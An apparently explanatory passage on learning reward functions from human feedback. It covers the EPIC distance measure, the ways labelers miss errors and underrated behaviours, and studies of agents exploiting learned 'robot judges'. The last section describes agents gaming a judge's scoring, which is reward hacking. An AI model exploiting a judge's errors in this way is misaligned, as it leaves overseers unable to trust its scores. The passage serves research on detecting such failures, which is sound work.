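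Comparing reward functions directly would avoid some compute-heavy training. Yu and colleagues describe a measure called EPIC, which removes differences that can't affect the best policy, such as potential-based shaping, and calculates how closely the remaining rewards agree. A small EPIC distance guarantees that the resulting policies perform similarly. But checking a learned reward this way requires the true reward, which designers usually lack when they ask for feedback. Casper and colleagues note that designers normally train an agent and ask people to judge it instead. If the same people supplied the training labels, they can miss a mistake in the agent's behavior that they also missed when labeling.

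Collecting new labels during training helps more with overrated behaviours than with underrated ones. People can mark down an overrated behaviour when it appears in new clips, as in the Atari experiments. But if the reward model underrates a good behaviour, the agent stops doing it, so nobody gets a chance to correct the score. Casper and colleagues warn that such errors can build up once the agent stops trying different things. They consider the problem tractable, but asking for labels more often won't solve it unless the agent also keeps exploring.

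Wan and colleagues finished their literature search in early July 2026 and found that researchers rarely reported a judge's accuracy together with the performance of a policy trained on it. *CriticHack*, published in October, reports both for the same robot judges. It covers only two tasks, so a designer still can't look up how long it is safe to train on a given score.

There is also no shared benchmark for how easily an agent can exploit different robot judges. Wan and colleagues recommend searching for failures that a judge wrongly accepts, and measuring the judge's error on the first and last versions of the agent. The search would reveal weaknesses before training, and comparing the two errors would show whether training had made the judge less reliable.
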